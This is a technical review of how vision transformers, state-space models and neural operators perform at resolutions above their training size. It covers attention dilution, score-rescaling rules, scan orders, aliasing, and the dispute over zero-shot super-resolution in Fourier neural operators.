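Bruce ran eleven public ImageNet classifiers at up to sixteen times the token count they were trained on. For the six with a class token and a learned position table, Bruce also measured how the class token's attention changed as crops were enlarged from 224 to 896 pixels. One measure was entropy, which is zero when a single patch has all the weight and ln N when N patches share it equally. If the scores keep their range, entropy should rise by 1 for each unit of ln N, and the highest patch score should stay flat. Entropy rose by 0.98 to 1.00, and the slope of the highest patch score was between −0.05 and 0.15.

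The softmax denominator, which is the sum of the exponentiated scores, grew more slowly than the patch count. Its log-log slope was 0.77 to 0.91, so sixteen times as many patches made it about 8 to 12 times larger. Nearly all of the slowing came from later layers. The slope was close to 1 in the first third of the network and between 0.57 and 0.83 in the last third. Pretrained networks therefore offset some of the dilution, but not most of it.

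Registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that some transformers use for their own computation, lose weight in the same way. When a head finds nothing relevant, it can put its weight on a register, which then acts as an attention sink. This gets harder as the number of patches grows, because the sink's score must be high enough to outweigh all the irrelevant patches when there is no match, but low enough for a match to outweigh it when there is one. Bruce calculated that if all patch scores lie between −3 and 3, then beyond about 200 patches no sink score can both give the sink at least half the weight when there is no match and give a match more than half when there is one.

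The study measured the loss using ln(a/(1 − a)), the log-odds of the share a of attention that registers receive. The predicted slope is −1 per unit of ln N. Small transformers that Bruce trained for controlled comparisons had a slope of about −0.96. In five production models with registers, the share fell more slowly, with slopes from −0.35 to −0.78. At those rates, a register share of 20% would fall to between 3% and 9% over a sixteenfold increase in tokens.

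Three of the five were versions of DINOv2, whose training included images of up to 518 pixels. Their register share barely changed between 224 and 336 pixels and fell only above the training sizes. This suggests that a network can learn to keep the share steady if it is trained on larger images.

### The multiplier that restores a weight

Multiplying every score by a number c before softmax makes attention sharper. In the simplified head, it turns the top key's lead into cg, so its odds against n rivals become e^(cg)/n. These match the training odds, e^g/n_tr, when

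c = 1 + ln(n/n_tr) / g

where n_tr is the number of rivals at the training size. For a head that gave its top key half the weight, g = ln n_tr, and the formula simplifies to c = ln n / ln n_tr. This is the log-ratio rule. From 224 to 896 pixels it gives about 1.52 when the class token is counted too. Heads that concentrate more or less strongly need a different multiplier:

| Top key's weight at 224 pixels | Its lead, g | Weight at 896, scores unchanged | Multiplier that restores it | Weight at 896 with the log ratio |
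|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 0.7% | 1.90 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3 | 5.9% | 1.53 | 50% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 36% | 1.37 | 97% |

One multiplier for the whole network therefore sharpens some heads too much and others too little.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2023) started from a different assumption in *Training-free Diffusion Model Adaptation for Variable-Sized Text-to-Image Synthesis*, that each query's scores follow a normal distribution with variance σ². Entropy is then about ln N − σ²/2. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies σ² by c², so they set c to the square root of the log ratio, or 1.23 at 896 pixels. Both terms then grow in proportion to ln N. By their formula, this keeps entropy at a fixed fraction of its maximum, not at a fixed value. The square-root rule suits the simplified head if that head gave its top key more than 99% of the weight.

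*FiTv2* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) multiplies attention scores in an image generator by √ln(N/N_tr), with a minimum of 1, so the rule has no effect until the token count has grown about 2.7-fold. YaRN, the language-model method that also adjusts RoPE's angles, has a score multiplier that becomes (1 + 0.1 ln(N/N_tr))² when applied to token counts. At sixteen times the training token count, the two multipliers are 1.67 and 1.63.

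Theory does not single out one of these rules. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a model in which all pairs of tokens are about equally similar. In that model, the right multiplier grows like ln n. If the multiplier is too small, attention pulls all the tokens towards one direction, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the threshold grows like the square root of ln n.

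Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, found a third law: when the keys are random points on a surface with D dimensions, the multiplier must grow like n^(2/D). A sixteenfold increase in tokens would then require a multiplier of about 1.74 if D is 10 and 1.32 if D is 20. Bruno and colleagues argue that the three laws are compatible because each describes a different pattern of competing scores. Experiments are needed to determine which pattern best describes a trained vision transformer.

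### Rescaling eleven public classifiers

Bruce multiplied every attention score by the log ratio at test time without changing the weights. The table shows accuracy on enlarged crops with sixteen times as many tokens as in training, which corresponds to 896 pixels for the first nine models and 1,024 for the two with registers.

| Model | Training size | Enlarged, unchanged | Enlarged, rescaled | Share of loss recovered |
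|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% | 45% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 59.7% | 67.1% | 33% |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8% | 64.9% | 67.8% | 16% |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 39% |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1% | 46.3% | 45.6% | −2% |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8% | 72.0% | 73.7% | 12% |
| Axial RoPE ViT-S | 81.2% | 24.3% | 37.5% | 23% |
| Axial RoPE ViT-B | 83.7% | 56.9% | 67.4% | 39% |
| Mixed RoPE ViT-B | 83.8% | 49.6% | 63.2% | 40% |
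| ViT-M, registers | 83.5% | 60.9% | 65.0% | 18% |
| ViT-Betwixt, registers | 83.7% | 52.3% | 55.6% | 10% |

Rescaling helped ten of the eleven models, by up to 21.9 points, but the median model recovered only 23% of what it had lost. On resized originals, all eleven gained between 0.6 and 18.8 points, and the median recovery was 33%. On the enlarged crops, the three rotary models gained an average of 12.4 points, so the benefit does not depend on interpolating a position table.

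The gains are small when images are only modestly enlarged. DeiT-S gained 0.6 points at 320 pixels, 3.2 at 448 and 10.6 at 640. At the largest size, every model was still less accurate than at its training size, so shrinking the image remains better for these classifiers.

AugReg2 ViT-B, the one model that lost accuracy, did worse at 640 pixels, where rescaling lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points. A possible reason is that, under the formula for c, heads that already concentrate strongly need a smaller multiplier. Bruce measured how far the top patch's score led the others in each head at the training size. AugReg2 ViT-B had the largest median lead of the six models with position tables, 2.52 compared with 1.75 to 2.31 for the others. Its best multiplier at 896 pixels, 1.2, was also the smallest of the five models tested.

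This explanation gets the direction right but not the size. With a lead of 1.75 to 2.52, the top patch gets only 3% to 6% of the patch weight, whereas the log ratio assumes it gets half. For such heads the formula gives multipliers of 2.10 to 2.59, but the best ones in practice were 1.2 to 1.7. Perhaps accuracy depends mostly on a minority of heads with more concentrated attention, but the measurements don't show which heads those are.

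### Which rule works best?

To compare the rules, Bruce also calibrated a constant for each model, choosing among values from 0.9 to 2.0. The table shows accuracy on held-out images enlarged to 896 pixels. Its columns are ordered from the smallest multiplier to the largest, with the calibrated constant last.

| Model | None (1) | Square root (1.23) | Log ratio (1.52) | YaRN (1.63) | FiTv2 (1.66) | Calibrated constant |
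|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 31.8% | 46.1% | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 54.4% (1.7) |
| DeiT-B | 60.1% | 65.4% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.7% | 67.8% (1.6) |
| DeiT III-B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% (1.5) |
| AugReg ViT-S | 48.6% | 59.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 62.0% (1.4) |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 46.6% | 52.8% | 46.6% | 43.5% | 42.9% | 52.8% (1.2) |

For four of the models, any multiplier between 1.5 and 1.7 works about equally well. The fifth does best near the square-root rule, and larger multipliers lower its score by up to ten points.

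The best multiplier clearly grows faster with token count than the square-root rule predicts. Its slope against the log ratio was 0.945 (95% interval 0.635 to 1.266), where 1 would match the log ratio and 0.454 the square root. It is unclear whether this makes the log ratio more accurate across public models. The log ratio led the square root by 1.24 points on average, but the interval ran from −2.87 to 4.87. Its small leads over the FiTv2 and YaRN rules are also within the uncertainty, as is the calibrated constant's 1.53-point advantage, which comes almost entirely from AugReg2 ViT-B.

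The result was clearer in the controlled models, which were fifteen small transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with three training runs for each of five kinds of attention. The log ratio beat the square root in all 60 comparisons, by an average of 1.85 points at sixteen times the tokens. The result is probably so consistent partly because the models share one size and one training recipe.

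Bruce also tested whether sharper attention would help at any image size, by finding the best multiplier for each model at 224 pixels and keeping it fixed on larger images. At 896 pixels, the fixed multiplier gained 1.2 points over no rescaling, and the log ratio gained another 4.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from letting the multiplier grow with the image.

### Is the spread itself harmful?

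Higher attention entropy does not necessarily make a model worse. Suppose each patch in an image is replaced by sixteen exact copies with the same attention scores. Each copy gets a sixteenth of the original patch's weight, and entropy rises by ln 16, the increase predicted for dilution. But the sixteen copies together get the same weight as the original patch, so the head's output does not change.

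Bruce tested this by repeating each patch token sixteen times inside the networks. In the controlled models, the copies lowered scores by 0 to 2.3 points, while enlarging the images lowered them by about 25. In seven public models, the copies lowered scores by 0.8 to 6.1 points, compared with 19 to 48 for enlargement. Most of the loss from enlargement must therefore come from the ways an enlarged image differs from a set of copies, such as unfamiliar patch contents and position vectors.

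The copies do some harm because the class token and the registers are not copied, so their share of the attention falls. Adding ln 16 to the scores of these tokens alone restores their share exactly, because it multiplies their exponentiated scores by 16, just as copying multiplies the patches' total. Bruce then applied this offset to real enlargements. The table shows gains and losses in points on held-out images, starting with the model that loses the most from enlargement.

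| Model | Loss from copies | Loss from enlargement | Gain from offset | Gain from log ratio | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 6.1 | 48.0 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 4.5 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 4.2 | 33.0 | 3.2 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| ViT-Betwixt, registers | 5.5 | 31.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 14.4 |
| ViT-M, registers | 2.4 | 22.4 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| DeiT-B | 0.8 | 22.1 | −1.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
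| DeiT III-B | 2.2 | 19.0 | −1.7 | 3.1 | −2.0 |

The offset gains 19.6 points in AugReg2 ViT-B, the model that the log ratio does not help. It also helps the three other models that lose the most from enlargement and slightly harms the rest. With only seven models, this pattern needs more testing before it can guide the choice of correction. The offset must do more than restore the lost share, because in three of the four models it helps, it recovers more than was lost to the copies. It gained nothing in the controlled models.

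The log ratio doesn't work by restoring the attention pattern from the training size. In earlier experiments by Bruce, it undid only 17% to 26% of the rise in entropy and moved the class token's attention further from its 224-pixel pattern in all nine models tested. It also doesn't work mainly by protecting sinks. At eight times the tokens, controlled models with ordinary softmax gained 4.5 points from rescaling, about as much as the 4.1 points gained by those with registers.

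Another possible explanation is the token merging that Chen and colleagues describe, in which weak scaling makes tokens too similar. Bruce measured token diversity as the share of the tokens' squared length that remains after subtracting their average. Diversity fell on larger images in every model, as the theory suggests, but rescaling did not restore it in any of the fifteen controlled models, even though their accuracy improved.

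In public models, part of the gain from rescaling comes from local heads, which put at least half of a patch's attention on the 3 by 3 block of patches around it. In DeiT-S, rescaling only these heads gained 15.1 points, while rescaling only the others gained 5.8. The controlled models have almost no local heads and still gain about 5 points, so local heads can't be the whole explanation.

Evidence from language models also counts against the idea that spreading attention more widely is harmful. Among the models compared in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), those with higher attention entropy handled contexts longer than their training length better, as did those that put more weight on the first 100 tokens. Both relationships are correlations, and the second is moderate (R² = 0.38). Also, lengthening a text usually adds new content, unlike enlarging a photograph.

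A single multiplier may be too crude a correction. *Scale-invariant attention* (2025) describes a change to the scores that depends on each token's position, and reports considerably lower prediction error when language models trained on short texts run on longer ones. This method is closer to the distance penalties of ALiBi and LookHere. Bruce notes that the log ratio could be combined with such encodings, but did not test this.

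## Do state-space models cope better with longer scans of an image?

State-space models avoid the dilution problem because they have no softmax over patches. A larger image simply means a longer scan, but patches that touch in the picture can be far apart in the sequence.

Substituting the state update, h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, into itself shows how much of each earlier patch reaches the output, y_t = C h_t:

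y_t = CB x_t + CAB x_{t−1} + CA²B x_{t−2} + …

Each step back in the scan multiplies a patch's contribution by another factor of A. If A were the single number 0.95, the contribution would shrink by 5% per step.

### How far apart neighbours end up

The simplest way to flatten a grid is to read it row by row, like text. Each patch then comes one step after its left-hand neighbour and a full row after the patch above it. If the state keeps 95% of a patch's contribution at each step, 49% of the upper patch's contribution remains after a 14-patch row, but under 4% remains after a 64-patch row.

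The loss is greater if the larger image shows the same scene in finer detail. The spot that used to be one patch up is now about 4.6 rows up, or 293 steps back, and less than a millionth of its contribution survives. Vision Mamba also scans the rows backwards, which lets information travel up the image as well as down, but the number of steps is the same. The survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024) lists other scan orders, including zigzags, diagonals, spirals and the Hilbert curve, which folds back on itself to keep nearby patches close together in the sequence.

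Trained networks do not follow this illustration exactly. VMamba also scans the columns in both directions, so the patch directly above is one step away on any grid. In the finer image, the point 4.6 rows up is 4.6 steps back along the column and keeps 79% of its contribution. A patch diagonally above is far away in all four scans, but two layers can reach it, one along the row and the next along the column.

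VMamba's blocks also contain a 3 by 3 convolution, which links vertical neighbours directly. According to *VMamba*, removing it lowers accuracy by 1.4 points with a single one-way scan but by only 0.4 with the four-way scan. These tests used 224-pixel images, so they do not show which scan order works best on larger ones.

The rate of decay also varies from patch to patch. Mamba computes a step size Δ from each token, and for one channel the share that survives a stretch of the scan is

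exp(−λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n))

where λ is a learned rate. A retention of 95% per step corresponds to λΔ = 0.051. If the network gave the patches in between a step size averaging 22% of that, 49% of the contribution would survive 64 steps, as it did over 14. A network could in principle learn small steps for background patches and so carry an object's features across them. (Changing the step size by hand when the grid gets finer is the approach of S4ND, an earlier state-space model.)

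This decay has the same form as ALiBi's distance penalty, which multiplies a patch's unnormalised weight by e^(−m · dist), but the scan never divides by the total weight. With 95% retention, the weights of the current patch and all earlier ones can never add up to more than 20 times the current patch's weight. A scan of 196 patches nearly reaches that limit, so extra patches add little to any one state. The state's range is still roughly fixed in patches, so it covers less of the scene as resolution rises, much as a convolutional filter does.

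### VMamba at unseen sizes

An appendix to the VMamba paper gives the most direct evidence. The researchers took small networks trained at 224 pixels and ran them unchanged on ImageNet images of up to 768 pixels. For the last column, they retrained only the final classifier, at 768 pixels.

| Network | 224 | 288 | 384 | 512 | 640 | 768 | 768, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
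| VMamba-T | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% | 78.6% | 74.7% | 79.2% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 79.0% | 76.6% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | 81.9% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 79.8% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| HiViT-T | 81.9% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 82.2% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 74.3% | 69.5% | 76.9% |
| DeiT-S | 80.7% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 69.6% |

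VMamba-T is the most accurate network at every image size, and *VMamba* describes its performance as the most stable. Between 224 and 768 pixels, VMamba-T loses 7.9 points of accuracy, while ConvNeXt-T loses 12.6 and DeiT-S loses 19.7. But Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention inside windows, loses only 8.1. VMamba-T leads Swin-T by 1.4 points at 224 pixels and 1.6 at 768, so most of its lead is unrelated to image size. The researchers did enlarge Swin's windows in proportion to the image, a test-time adjustment that VMamba does not need.

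Small changes to VMamba-T's design make more difference than replacing it with Swin-T. Another version of VMamba-T, with fewer layers and wider state-space blocks, starts at 82.5% and falls only to 76.1%.

Every network in the table is most accurate at 288 pixels, probably because random cropping enlarges objects during training, as Touvron and colleagues found for ResNet-50. At 384 pixels and above, they are all less accurate than on the same photographs at 224, although VMamba's accuracy holds up fairly well.

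Retraining the classifier helps DeiT-S most, by 8.6 points. It helps ConvNeXt-T by 7.4 points, which cuts VMamba-T's lead over ConvNeXt-T at 768 pixels from 5.2 points to 2.3. Much of ConvNeXt's loss therefore occurs at the end of the network.

Softmax dilution cannot explain the losses of 8 to 13 points in XCiT-S12, VMamba and ConvNeXt. XCiT-S12 computes attention between channels instead of patches, so extra patches do not add terms to its softmax, and VMamba and ConvNeXt have no softmax over patches.

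VMamba's advantage is more certain in computation. Increasing the image's height and width from 224 to 768 pixels multiplies VMamba's operations by 11.7, roughly in proportion to the total number of pixels, and DeiT-S's by 21. At the larger size, VMamba-T processed 149 images per second, compared with 90 for DeiT-S and 53 for Swin-T.

### How other mixed designs compare

Fuller and colleagues tested a wider set of public networks at up to 1,024 pixels in an appendix to the LookHere paper. None is a state-space model, but the results show how much accuracy comparable designs lose. They include ConvFormer, which uses convolutions throughout, CAFormer, which replaces them with attention in its later stages, and Twins, which alternates local and global attention.

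| Network | 224 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 82.9% | 73.4% | 39.5% | 17.6% |
| ConvFormer-B36 | 84.6% | 79.5% | 58.2% | 37.5% |
| CAFormer-B36 | 85.3% | 83.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |
| CAFormer-B36, pre-trained on more images | 87.2% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| Swin-T | 80.9% | 78.3% | 72.2% | 61.1% |
| XCiT-S12 | 81.7% | 80.4% | 74.5% | 65.5% |
| Twins-SVT-L | 83.4% | 81.0% | 76.5% | 69.0% |

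Between 224 and 768 pixels, the networks with attention in at least some layers lose 7 to 14 points, and VMamba-T loses 7.9, near the low end of that range. The same study's plain transformers lose 13.5 points with a learned position table, 9.1 with RoPE, 6.6 with ALiBi and 2.9 with the 45-degree LookHere. VMamba-T therefore loses less than the RoPE transformer, more than the ALiBi one and much more than the LookHere one. The comparison is rough, because those transformers are larger and were trained for half as many epochs.

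A network's family predicts poorly how well it will handle higher resolutions. ConvFormer-S18 scores 39.5% at 768 pixels, whereas ConvNeXt-T, also a convolutional network, scored 69.5% in the VMamba test. The two CAFormers share an architecture, but the one with more pre-training starts 2 points higher and finishes nearly 8 points lower.

Scores for the same model also vary between laboratories. Both studies tested Swin-T and XCiT-S12, and at 768 pixels their results differ by 0.8 points for Swin-T and 2.0 for XCiT-S12. VMamba-T's 1.6-point lead over Swin-T is within the range of these differences, although the two scores being compared come from the same pipeline.

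### Results that involve retraining

Several recent comparisons favour state-space models on large images, but only after further training. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) compared VMamba-T with MambaOut-T, a network of similar layout that replaces the state-space scan with 7 by 7 convolutions and a gate. At 224 pixels, MambaOut scored 81.5% and VMamba 81.3%. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning at 768 pixels, VMamba scored 83.4% and MambaOut 83.3%.

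A gap of 0.1 points is about 50 of the 50,000 validation images, too few to establish that either network is better. A network without any state-space scan does about as well at 768 pixels after training at that resolution.

Yu and Park explain the small reversal by how the two networks store information in their final tokens. When they rescaled every token vector to length one, keeping only its direction, and passed single tokens to the classifier, the average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut. They also replaced one token at a time with the image's average token and measured the drop in the score of the correct class. In VMamba, the evidence was spread over much of the object, while MambaOut relied on a few tokens with long vectors. They argue that this reliance becomes less stable as the number of tokens grows.

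The measurements show that the networks differ, but not that scanning causes the difference. VMamba's longest tokens tend to lie in the background, and they still did when Yu and Park removed the scan and retrained the network. The main evidence for a link to image size is the 0.1-point gap. VMamba's advantage was larger in segmentation, where the network labels every pixel (47.9 against 47.1 on one standard test and 81.6 against 79.2 on another), again after fine-tuning.

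State-space models have also done well as image encoders in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, put different frozen encoders into the same system and trained the language model and a small connector around each one. At the training size, with 224-pixel images and 196 visual tokens, the version with VMamba-T scored 39.2 on tests of locating objects, compared with 17.8 for a small vision transformer.

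Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla gave their larger images, of up to 1,333 by 800 pixels, to encoders already trained on object detection at that size. The results were erratic. VMamba-S scored 47.9 on locating objects, but the smaller VMamba-T and the larger VMamba-B scored about 15. Of the three transformer encoders, the smallest scored 43.7 and the two larger ones scored 13.1 and 35.4, and the paper counts both of these lower scores as cases of collapse. Training at the larger size evidently does not guarantee stable results for either family, but the experiment did not test sizes the encoders had never processed.

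### When a linear recurrence extrapolates

*Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) studies theoretically when a recurrence keeps working beyond its training length. In its setup, a student network learns to copy a teacher, and both use the linear update above with fixed matrices. The student trains on sequences of length k. Its state has more than k entries, and the teacher's state has d̂ entries.

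The numbers CB, CAB, CA²B and so on completely describe what such a network does, and training sequences of length k reveal only the first k of them. A student with a large state can match those k numbers perfectly and then do something quite different at longer lengths. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that such students always exist. They also prove that gradient descent avoids them, so that the student matches the teacher at every length, under these conditions:

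- The training length k is greater than 2d̂.
- The matrix A is symmetric in both networks.
- B is the transpose of C in the teacher and in the student's starting weights, which random weights close to zero come to satisfy approximately early in training.
- Training, idealised as infinitely small steps, brings the error to zero.

The proof uses the fact that, under these conditions and after rescaling so that CB = 1, each number CAʲB is the average of Zʲ, where Z is a random variable whose possible values are the eigenvalues of A. The teacher's Z takes at most d̂ values, and a known theorem shows that the first 2d̂ averages determine such a variable. With d̂ = 1, the teacher's Z always equals some number a. A student that matches the first two averages has mean a and mean square a², so its variance is zero. Its Z must therefore also always equal a, so every later number matches.

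In experiments with d̂ = 5, the error on long sequences was low once k exceeded 10, as the theorem predicts. The threshold was also twice the teacher's state size for linear networks that did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, and around four times that size for GRUs, which are nonlinear.

A 224-pixel image gives 196 patches, which would be enough for a teacher with a state of up to 97 entries. But the theorem does not cover Mamba, which changes its matrices with every token and stacks many layers with nonlinear operations between them. It also does not cover tasks that a linear update cannot represent, such as some kinds of exact state tracking.

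Extrapolating to longer sequences is not enough to handle larger images, because the right rule can depend on the width of the grid. One of the teachers in these experiments is a delay line, which outputs the input it received a fixed number of steps earlier. In a row-by-row scan of a 14-wide grid, a delay of 14 retrieves the patch above. On a 64-wide grid, a student that extrapolated this rule perfectly would still use a delay of 14, which would usually retrieve the patch 14 columns to the left.

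### Recent tests

One solution is to give the network each patch's horizontal and vertical distance from the previous patch, so that it does not need the width of the grid. Choi, Kim and Kim (2025) do this in *MambaEye*, feeding a one-way Mamba network 16-pixel patches from random places in the image. They trained it on sequences of 1,024 patches, extended this to 2,048 in a short fine-tuning run, and tested it on 4,096 patches from images of up to 1,536 pixels. Random order worked much better than a row-by-row scan.

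The small version of MambaEye outperforms FractalMamba++, which scans along a fractal path, on images above 1,280 pixels, but FractalMamba++ reaches a higher peak at medium sizes. This is only partly a test of unseen sizes. During training, Choi and colleagues pasted photographs onto blank canvases of 224 to 1,024 pixels without enlarging them, so the network trained on long moves between patches but not on very large objects. At 1,536 pixels, a scan of 4,096 patches covers at most 44% of the image. Because the network differs from the other models in its training loss, patch order and position signal, the comparison does not show which of these helps.

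Few controlled studies have tested state-space models at image sizes they were not trained on. Isolating the effect of the scan would require training one network with several scan orders under the same recipe, then running each version on larger images. No published study appears to have done this across the main designs. Papers on new networks often measure speed instead. *SF-Mamba* (2026), for example, reports throughput but not accuracy in its high-resolution comparison, which covers images of up to 3,584 pixels. Its figures also show that a linear operation count does not guarantee linear running time. With 32 images at a time, VMamba-T slowed from 107 images per second at 896 pixels to 5 at 1,792, a 21-fold drop for four times as many pixels.

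## Can a model trained on coarse samples work on finer ones?

Scanning models, like ordinary convolutional filters, cover less of the scene on a finer grid. Another approach is to learn a filter as a continuous function of position and treat the pixels as samples. Because such a filter has a value at every point, it can run on a grid of any density. When the grid becomes twice as fine, the program reads the filter at points half as far apart, so the filter still covers the same part of the scene.

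### A filter over continuous space

Nguyen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *S4ND*, built such a filter from a state-space model. In continuous form the state follows x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t), where u is the input, and the output is C x(t). This is equivalent to sliding the following filter over the input:

K(t) = C e^(tA) B

The filter is a weighted sum of simple components, most of them decaying waves. A and B determine the components, and C determines their weights. For an image, S4ND learns one filter per axis, so it doesn't have to arrange the pixels in a sequence. It multiplies these filters, K(t₁, t₂) = K₁(t₁) · K₂(t₂), to get one that spans the whole image.

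The network samples K with a step size Δ. If the image doubles in width and height, the user halves Δ and keeps the weights unchanged. In the last section's example, the state keeps 95% of a patch's contribution at each step. On a grid four times as fine, Δ is a quarter as large, so the state keeps 98.7% at each step and 95% after four steps.

### Aliasing and the Nyquist limit

Adjusting the step size is not enough, because a coarse grid cannot represent every wave in the filter. A grid with r samples across the picture can represent at most r/2 complete waves, which is the Nyquist limit. Waves above this limit appear as lower-frequency ones, an effect called aliasing. On a grid of 8 samples, the limit is 4 waves. A pattern with 7 waves has the value cos(2π · 7k/8) at sample k, which equals cos(2πk/8), the value of a pattern with one wave. The two patterns are therefore indistinguishable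 on this grid.

Suppose a filter trained on 8-pixel images contains a component with 7 waves across the image. On that grid, it acts exactly like a broad component with one wave, so training sets its strength as if it were one. A 32-pixel grid can represent all 7 waves, so the component becomes a fine ripple that was absent during training.

Nguyen and colleagues remove such components by bandlimiting, which sets to zero the coefficient of any component whose frequency times Δ exceeds α/2. In theory, α = 1 corresponds to the Nyquist limit. But the components decay, so they are not pure waves, and the cutoff often has to be lower in practice.

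### From 8 pixels to 32

The main test used CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of object. Nguyen and colleagues shrank the pictures to 16×16 and 8×8 pixels, trained networks at one size and ran them at larger sizes.

| Training size | Test size | S4ND | Ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| 16 | 16 | 88.8% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 32 | 88.8% | 73.1% |
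| 8 | 8 | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 78.9% | 57.4% |
| 8 | 32 | 73.7% | 33.1% |

When trained at 8 pixels and tested at 32, S4ND leads ordinary convolution by 40.6 points, mostly because the convolution's filters have a fixed reach in pixels and its accuracy collapses. When training and test sizes match, the lead is 1.2 to 2.2 points. On ImageNet at 224 pixels, putting S4ND layers into a ConvNeXt changed accuracy from 82.1% to 82.2%. The 40.6-point lead therefore reflects how the networks handle a change in resolution, and is almost no evidence of which one is the better classifier.

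The table also includes a baseline that shrinks the image back to the training resolution. The 8-pixel test images are shrunken copies of the 32-pixel ones, so an ordinary convolutional network given shrunken images scores 76.0%, more than S4ND scores on the full 32-pixel images. For S4ND, shrinking scores 4.5 points higher than extrapolating when the resolution changes fourfold, and the two score the same when it changes twofold.

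The tuning probably inflates S4ND's scores a little. For each test size, the team kept the checkpoint from the epoch that scored best at that size, then reported its score on the same validation images. Labelled large images were therefore used to choose the model, though not to train it. The team also tried four initialisations and five cutoffs for S4ND on CIFAR-10, but only two kinds of ordinary convolution. These differences are unlikely to account for a 40-point gap, but they could matter for the small gaps.

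The S4ND paper tests models on predicting 40 yes-or-no attributes from photographs of faces. After training at 128 pixels, accuracy fell from 91.6% at that size to 90.1% at 160 pixels for S4ND, and from 91.1% to 80.5% for ordinary convolution. After training at 64 pixels, S4ND's accuracy fell from 91.0% at that size to 84.7% at 160. The paper has no such test on ImageNet.

S4ND scored more than 20 points lower in some settings without its frequency filter. In the test from 8 to 32 pixels, setting the filter's cutoff, α, to 0.5 or above gave good results in training, but accuracy at 32 pixels fell as α rose. Very low values hurt both because they left too few components. The pattern was the same for every family of components the team tried. As with the distance rules for attention, the best setting for the training size is not the best one for extrapolation.

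### Models that solve physical equations

The same idea has a longer history in scientific computing, where researchers train networks called neural operators to solve physical equations. A neural operator learns a map from one function to another, for example from the present state of a fluid to its later states. Simulations on fine grids take much more computation than coarse ones, so a model that could learn from coarse simulations and predict on fine grids would save a lot of computation.

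The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator. Each layer splits its input into waves, multiplies the lowest-frequency ones by learned weights and transforms the result back. Because the weights are tied to frequencies rather than grid points, the layer runs on any regular grid. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) used the term zero-shot super-resolution for predicting on a finer grid without training on fine data. In the demonstration described in *Neural Operator* (2021), a network trained on a turbulent flow at 64 by 64 points in space and 20 in time ran at 256 by 256 points and 80 in time. It was the only model compared that could do this. The evidence was a picture of a predicted flow beside the true one, which shows that the large features were right but is a weak test of the small ones.

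### The challenge

In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on three standard problems: Darcy flow (fluid seeping through a porous material), the Burgers equation and turbulent Navier–Stokes flow. The table shows their mean squared errors for Darcy flow, in units of 0.0001, averaged over three training runs.

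| Training grid | Tested at 16 | Tested at 32 | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Every network was most accurate on the grid it was trained on. Training on 32 points and testing on 64 raised the error by about a third, and training on 16 and testing on 128 raised it more than fivefold.

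A finer grid changes both the spacing of the samples and the range of frequencies in the data. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these changes separately. To isolate spacing, they removed all waves above frequency 8 from the data and varied only the grid. The networks' outputs on unfamiliar grids contained energy above frequency 8, although neither the training data nor the test data had any. To isolate frequency content, they kept the grid at 128 points and gave the test data a wider range of frequencies than the training data. The error rose sharply at the high frequencies.

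They then tested two proposed remedies. Restricting the network to a fixed band of low frequencies gave accurate solutions within that band but little or no accuracy above it. Adding a penalty for violating the governing equation gave worse results than training on data alone, even at the smallest weight they tried. Only training on several resolutions together fitted the whole range of frequencies. Training on two resolutions gave good results at those two but no consistent gain at the others, so training on several resolutions widens the range covered in training more than it teaches the model to extrapolate.

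How the networks rank depends on the measure used. On the Navier–Stokes data, where low frequencies hold most of the energy, the band-limited networks had a lower average error than networks trained on several resolutions, despite missing the fine structure.

### A software fault and what it leaves unexplained

In *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) reject the conclusion. (Anandkumar is a co-author of the original method.) They trace the stripes in the published predictions to a bug in the software library, which mishandled the inverse Fourier transform on some graphics cards. They also object that the networks had no padding at the edges of the domain and used too many frequencies for the coarsest grid.

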